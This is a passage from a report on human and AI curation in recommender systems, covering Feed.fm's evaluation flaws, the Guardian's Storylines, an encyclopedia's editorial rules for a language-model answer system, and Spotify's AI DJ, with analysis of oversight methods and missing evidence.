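| Context | 169 | 120 | 49 | 4.08 points |
| Sound or unclear | 289 | 226 | 63 | 5.25 points |
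| All | 458 | 346 | 112 | 9.33 points |

The table divides the drop by the curators' reasons, and the filter and the head each affect both figures, so the 4.08 points cannot simply be credited to the filter and the 5.25 to the head. When the filter removes a Christmas song, another song takes its place. If the curator rejects the replacement for its style, the count of sound faults goes up even though the head has done nothing. Likewise, the head may push a song in the wrong language out of the top three. Sandler calls the split an accounting and suggests that Feed.fm could get a better estimate by running the first round's lists through the new filter to see which songs it would have removed, or by introducing the filter first and having the curators judge again before adding the head.

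Even the total drop of 9.33 points may not come entirely from the two changes. The curators knew they were using the new system and may have judged what they heard more generously because they expected an improvement. All four recorded a drop within five points of the average, so no single curator produced the result, but a shared expectation could have affected all of them.

A small change in strictness could matter because these judgements are often close. Two of the curators judged the same 134 pairs of songs and disagreed about 36 (Cohen's kappa 0.45). Three quarters of the disagreements were about sound. Feed.fm could have prevented the problem by mixing songs from the old and new systems in the same session without telling the curators which was which.

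The second round also tested on the same seeds that had supplied the training examples. Sandler set aside a fifth of the training seeds to decide when to stop training, and separate results for those seeds would have shown whether the head had learned anything general. The 400 seeds are less than 1% of the catalogue's 57,758 songs.

Missing judgements also make the rejection rates uncertain. In the first round, 51 of the 1,200 judgements lacked a verdict or a reason, and the 38.17% rejection rate includes them as acceptances. Only 269 of the 400 seeds have complete judgements in both rounds, partly because the system no longer served some seeds in the second. Sandler still reports 400 seeds and 1,200 judgements for the second round, without explaining how. If missing judgements counted as acceptances there too, the 28.83% rate is too low.

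The 269 complete seeds avoid this problem. For 76 of them, the curators rejected at least one song in the first round and none in the second, and for 27 the reverse was true. A difference this large is very unlikely to be chance. However, the curators knew about the change and the head had trained on these seeds, so the recommender probably improved on this workload, but by an uncertain amount.

Nobody checked whether listeners noticed the changes. Sandler proposes comparing skip rates on stations built before and after them, in apps with enough listeners. As evidence that better information about songs can affect listening, he cites an industry report on Amazon Music and Universal Music Group in which richer genre and mood data went along with 4.6% more streams and 7.8% fewer skips. That report concerns a different kind of service, one that learns from its listeners.

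### A language model as a fifth judge

The four curators judge songs alongside their regular work and can manage only about 1,200 per round, so Sandler suggests adding a language model as a judge. He has not tested one, but he gives reasons to expect it to work better on some faults than on others.

Context faults are the easier case. A model can read a song's lyrics and its tags for language, season or religion, and could check the whole catalogue for faults. It would be less useful if it read only the tags that the filter already uses, because both would miss a Christmas song without a seasonal tag. It might catch such a song by reading the lyrics or recognising the title.

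A model that only reads text cannot detect whether two songs differ in tempo or style. A model that processes audio might, but Feed.fm would first have to compare the model's judgments with those of its curators, who often disagree about these faults. If the model matched one curator but not another, it would be hard to tell whether it was good enough. Curators would then work mostly on the cases where the right answer is least certain.

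### Storylines at the Guardian

The Guardian has let a language model select articles for readers on a small scale. Its website has about 27,000 tag pages, each listing articles on a topic such as "Trump", usually newest first. In March 2026, ten of these pages carried a box called Storylines. Digiday's *Why The Guardian’s first reader-facing AI product isn’t a chatbot* reports how Chris Moran, the Guardian's head of editorial innovation, explained the system at a conference.

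The model receives the headlines of the latest 200 articles with a given tag and identifies three main storylines. The box shows articles from each storyline under a subtitle, and these three subtitles are the only words the model writes. The Guardian labels the box as AI-generated.

The model reads the headlines but not the articles themselves. Moran explained that this keeps it from treating an article as being about Brad Pitt just because the 17th paragraph mentions him in passing. Editors wrote the headlines, so the model relies on their judgement of what each article is about. But headlines can be vague. If an interview with flood victims is headlined something like "We had no warning", the model may not connect it with the floods.

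Moran describes Storylines as a curatorial tool. In this report's terms, the model acts as the curator, because it selects which of the 200 articles get extra prominence. The ordinary list of articles stays on the page, so readers can still find the ones the model leaves out, unlike a recruiter who sees only a shortlist.

Before the wider release, the Guardian asked 20 senior editors to review a set of at least ten boxes over two weeks and comment in detail. Its data scientists then used the comments to update the system. Moran expects to add more pages but says that the Guardian will never use Storylines on all 27,000 and will avoid certain kinds of page. The newspaper can also switch Storylines off entirely.

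### Reviewing samples and approving every item

Reviewing a sample of boxes is very different from approving each one before readers see it, though a publisher could call either human oversight. An editor who approves every box can correct a mistake before it does harm. Reviewing a sample can improve later boxes, but readers will still see any mistakes the model makes in boxes that no editor checks.

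Sample review can still be the better method in some cases. Suppose 90% of the boxes are good. An editor who checks every box, catches half of the bad ones and never spoils a good one leaves 5% bad. If comments on a sample help engineers raise the share of good boxes to 96%, only 4% are bad, and nobody has to check boxes each day. But the improvement lasts only as long as the news resembles the sample, and a sample from two ordinary weeks may not include a disputed election or a story whose facts change every hour.

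Sample size also matters. The rule of thumb in *Counting the Bandages* would suggest an error rate below about 1.5% if 200 boxes had no serious fault. The 20 editors could have covered 200 boxes if each looked at ten different ones. If they all looked at the same ten, the sample shows much less about how often the model fails, though it shows more about whether editors agree. Their comments also led to changes, after which the count would have to start again.

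If each of the 27,000 tag pages had a box that changed once a day, and an editor spent half a minute approving each new box, the checks would take 225 hours a day. For ten pages, they would take five minutes. The Guardian could therefore have an editor approve each new box at the scale Moran described, at least if the boxes changed only a few times a day. It would also learn how often editors object, which is useful to know before adding more pages.

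An off switch cannot replace either kind of review, because someone has to notice a fault before deciding to use the switch, and it removes the good boxes along with the bad ones. Staff training could help people notice faults. *The Guardian updates its AI policies around training, trust and in-house tools* reports that the newsroom requires all staff to take a course on how AI works and how to use it responsibly.

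### Editors write the instructions for an encyclopedia

Editors have even less opportunity to approve each item when an encyclopedia uses a language model to answer questions, because the model writes the answer while the reader waits. Enni and colleagues worked with a Nordic online encyclopedia that was building such a system. The system selects and presents material from the encyclopedia, though it is not quite a recommender because readers ask for what they want. The editors had to put their standards into words, much as a curator does when writing a rubric.

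The researchers held two workshops, each with four senior editors, and three editors attended both. At the first, in late 2025, the editors worried that the system would draw on outdated or contradictory articles and that its formal tone would put off young readers. They had a clear sense of what they wanted but could not yet turn it into instructions.

The second workshop, in spring 2026, therefore had them edit actual answers. The process had five steps:

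1. Before the workshop, the editors received 20 answers that a prototype had given to real users. Each chose three and edited them as they would any other text.
2. They presented their changes, and the group wrote down the values and limits behind them, including ones that conflicted.
3. The group resolved the conflicts or decided which value should come first.
4. The researchers then showed them four new answers, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 in deliberately unsuitable styles, such as a social media post with emojis. The editors could change something only if an entry on their list justified it. If none did, they had to revise the list.
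5. Finally, they ranked the entries by how valuable they were and how much work they would take.

When the editors worked on real answers, they found problems with the content. A user had asked about train departures, and the prototype described the geography and history of the stations before explaining that an encyclopedia was the wrong place to ask. The editors wanted the conclusion first. Another answer, about a form of neurodivergence, contained nothing false but left out context, so it could have strengthened a prejudice. The editors decided it had to be longer, although they generally wanted brief answers.

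The editors agreed that the answers in unsuitable styles contained the right information, but they disliked the tone, especially where the text addressed the reader directly. They had not mentioned this limit when they discussed style earlier. An editor who has trouble writing a rubric might similarly ask a model for some deliberately bad selections, since it can be easier to say what is wrong with a list than to describe a good one.

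The resulting standard has five values, including respecting readers' time and not talking down to them, and twelve rules for the system. The rules include beginning with a summary, defining essential concepts, placing historical facts in time and space, and avoiding figurative language. Software could check some rules, such as the one against addressing the reader, but others need judgement because no simple test can determine whether, for example, an answer about neurodivergence has enough context.

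The developers implemented the highest-ranked rules mainly by changing the model's instructions and input material and by restricting the form of its output. The system now writes in an impersonal third person instead of a conversational style. Each answer opens with a summary, followed by an optional note on how the system interpreted the question and a longer section for readers who want detail.

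### What the encyclopedia's editors could not change

Before the workshops, others on the project had decided what the system was for. It would answer only from the encyclopedia's own material, decline questions outside its scope, and prioritize the most relevant articles over complete coverage. The editors set the style of the answers within those limits.

They also had no guarantee that their rules would last. The encyclopedia's management owns the project and can override the standard or give it a low priority without asking them. Managers could well do this, because they cared at least as much about reaching younger and less educated readers and were more willing to give up the formal tone. One editor thought it acceptable for readers of an encyclopedia to have to make some effort.

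Enni and colleagues conclude that the editors influenced the design but had no power over it. They recommend making the editors formal co-owners, requiring an editorial procedure for any change to the standard, and regularly reviewing the system's answers. An editor who writes a newsletter's rubric likewise loses control of the selection if an engineer can later change the weights to get more clicks.

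The researchers describe the new format but do not report testing whether the answers follow the twelve rules or whether readers find the answers easier to understand. The five editors who took part were unusually experienced, and all those at the first workshop helped to train new colleagues. Less experienced editors might have found different problems or agreed less easily.

### Spotify's writers' room

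Spotify gave its editors a language model in February 2023, when it launched DJ, a feature that plays a personal selection of songs with spoken commentary. According to its launch announcement, reproduced with Spotify's *Responsibly Balancing What Goes Into Your Personalized Recommendations*, the company's existing recommendation software chose the songs. Editors used OpenAI's technology to produce facts about the music, and another system spoke the commentary in the synthetic voice of an employee, Xavier Jernigan. The language model therefore helped editors explain recommendations made by other software.

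Spotify called the arrangement a writers' room, and staffed it with music and culture experts, data curators and scriptwriters. The company said it would keep the commentary accurate and relevant. Checking commentary is easier than approving personal playlists, because once an editor has checked a fact about a singer, the DJ can use it for millions of listeners. In its launch accounts, Spotify did not say what share of the commentary an editor checked.

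They do include usage figures. On days when people used DJ, it accounted for 25% of their listening time, and more than half of those who tried it came back the next day. The figures cover only about a week after launch, when many listeners were probably using it out of curiosity. They also include no comparison with the same songs played without commentary, so they cannot show whether the editors' work made a difference.

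Spotify's Jernigan told Michigan Public (2024) that people are less likely to skip a song when they hear stories about it and know why the service recommended it. Spotify declined to share the research behind this claim. It could easily test the claim by leaving out the commentary for a random half of the songs and comparing how often listeners skip songs with and without it.

The company later adapted Llama, Meta's language model, to explain recommendations and write DJ commentary. Meta reports that this training improved the model's performance by up to 14% over the unmodified version, and that feedback from expert editors continues to shape the model. The figure comes from the companies themselves, and it does not show how either version would compare with commentary that editors wrote alone.

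By May 2026, 94 million subscribers had used DJ since its launch, according to Spotify's *Your Personalized DJ Experience Is Expanding With 4 New Languages*. That total doesn't show how many still use DJ. The page still calls DJ a beta version and mentions neither the writers' room nor the editors. They may still be involved, but the 2023 account is no longer good evidence of how Spotify produces the commentary.

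In November 2026, Spotify gave its AI DJ nine new voices and let listeners turn off most of its talking, as Washenko (2026) reported in *Spotify adds new voices for its AI DJ*. Some listeners had complained that it talked too much. With the new setting, the DJ speaks only briefly at the start of a session or when a listener asks for different music, according to International Business Times Australia's *Spotify's AI DJ Gets Nine New Voices and a Quiet Mode*. Listeners who use the setting still hear the songs the software chooses, but they miss most of the commentary that editors originally helped write.

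Spotify's editors also influence recommendations more directly. In an interview about the company's 2024 annual review, Spotify staff said editors choose songs for playlists, watch how listeners respond, and add successful songs to more playlists. The editors' choices also help the recommendation software with the cold-start problem, so people rather than a language model judge new songs in this case.

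### What listeners and editors say they want

A survey can show whether people want human oversight, but its wording matters. "Chosen by AI with human oversight" could describe a box like Storylines, where editors reviewed samples, or a newsletter in which an editor approved every article, and people might accept one and reject the other. A useful question would describe what the editor sees and can change.

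Spotify reported in 2023 that more than 81% of its listeners name personalisation when asked what they like most about the service. It did not give the sample or the exact wording. The figure also doesn't measure what listeners think of editors, because Spotify uses "personalisation" to mean a mixture of software and editorial work.

Enni and colleagues report that volunteer editors of the English-language Wikipedia voted 44 to 2 in March 2026 to ban language models from writing or rewriting articles. Supporters pointed to invented citations and the time volunteers would spend cleaning up. The 46 voters chose to take part and may not represent all of Wikipedia's editors. The vote was about writing, so a supporter of the ban could still welcome a model that suggests which articles need attention.

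### Comparisons, failures and workload

None of these operators reports comparing a curator alone, a model alone and the two together. Feed.fm comes closest with its two rounds, but the same curators took part in both, and no group kept using the old system. The Guardian could compare readers' use of the ten tag pages with their use of similar pages that have no box, but more clicks might only show that readers like having a box. It would also need to test a box made by an editor to find out whether the model chooses well.

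Operators also have little reason to publish their failures. Spotify's staff illustrated how editors and algorithms work together with Charli xcx's album *BRAT*, which editors heard early and promoted on several playlists, and which became one of 2024's successes. The staff did not mention any album that editors promoted but listeners ignored. Judging the editors would require knowing all the albums they backed that year and how each one did.

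Store Norske Leksikon, a Norwegian encyclopedia, disclosed that it had built its own chatbot and then decided not to launch it, because the models made up too much for the encyclopedia to take responsibility for the answers. Outsiders report other failures. Press Gazette's list of journalism's mistakes with AI includes a quotation in the *New York Times* that was really a model's summary of a politician's views. That error was in writing rather than selection. Poor selections are harder to expose because readers don't know which articles they might have seen instead.

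The accounts barely cover how long the work takes. Sandler writes that the curators are the bottleneck at Feed.fm but gives no hours. If a curator needs two minutes to compare two songs, a round of 1,200 judgements takes 40 hours, or ten hours for each of the four curators. The Guardian's editors gave feedback over two weeks, presumably on top of their other duties, and the encyclopedia's editors prepared at least 12 edited answers before their workshop began. An operator copying one of these designs would need to know how long such tasks take, how often they recur, and what other work the curators stop doing to do them.
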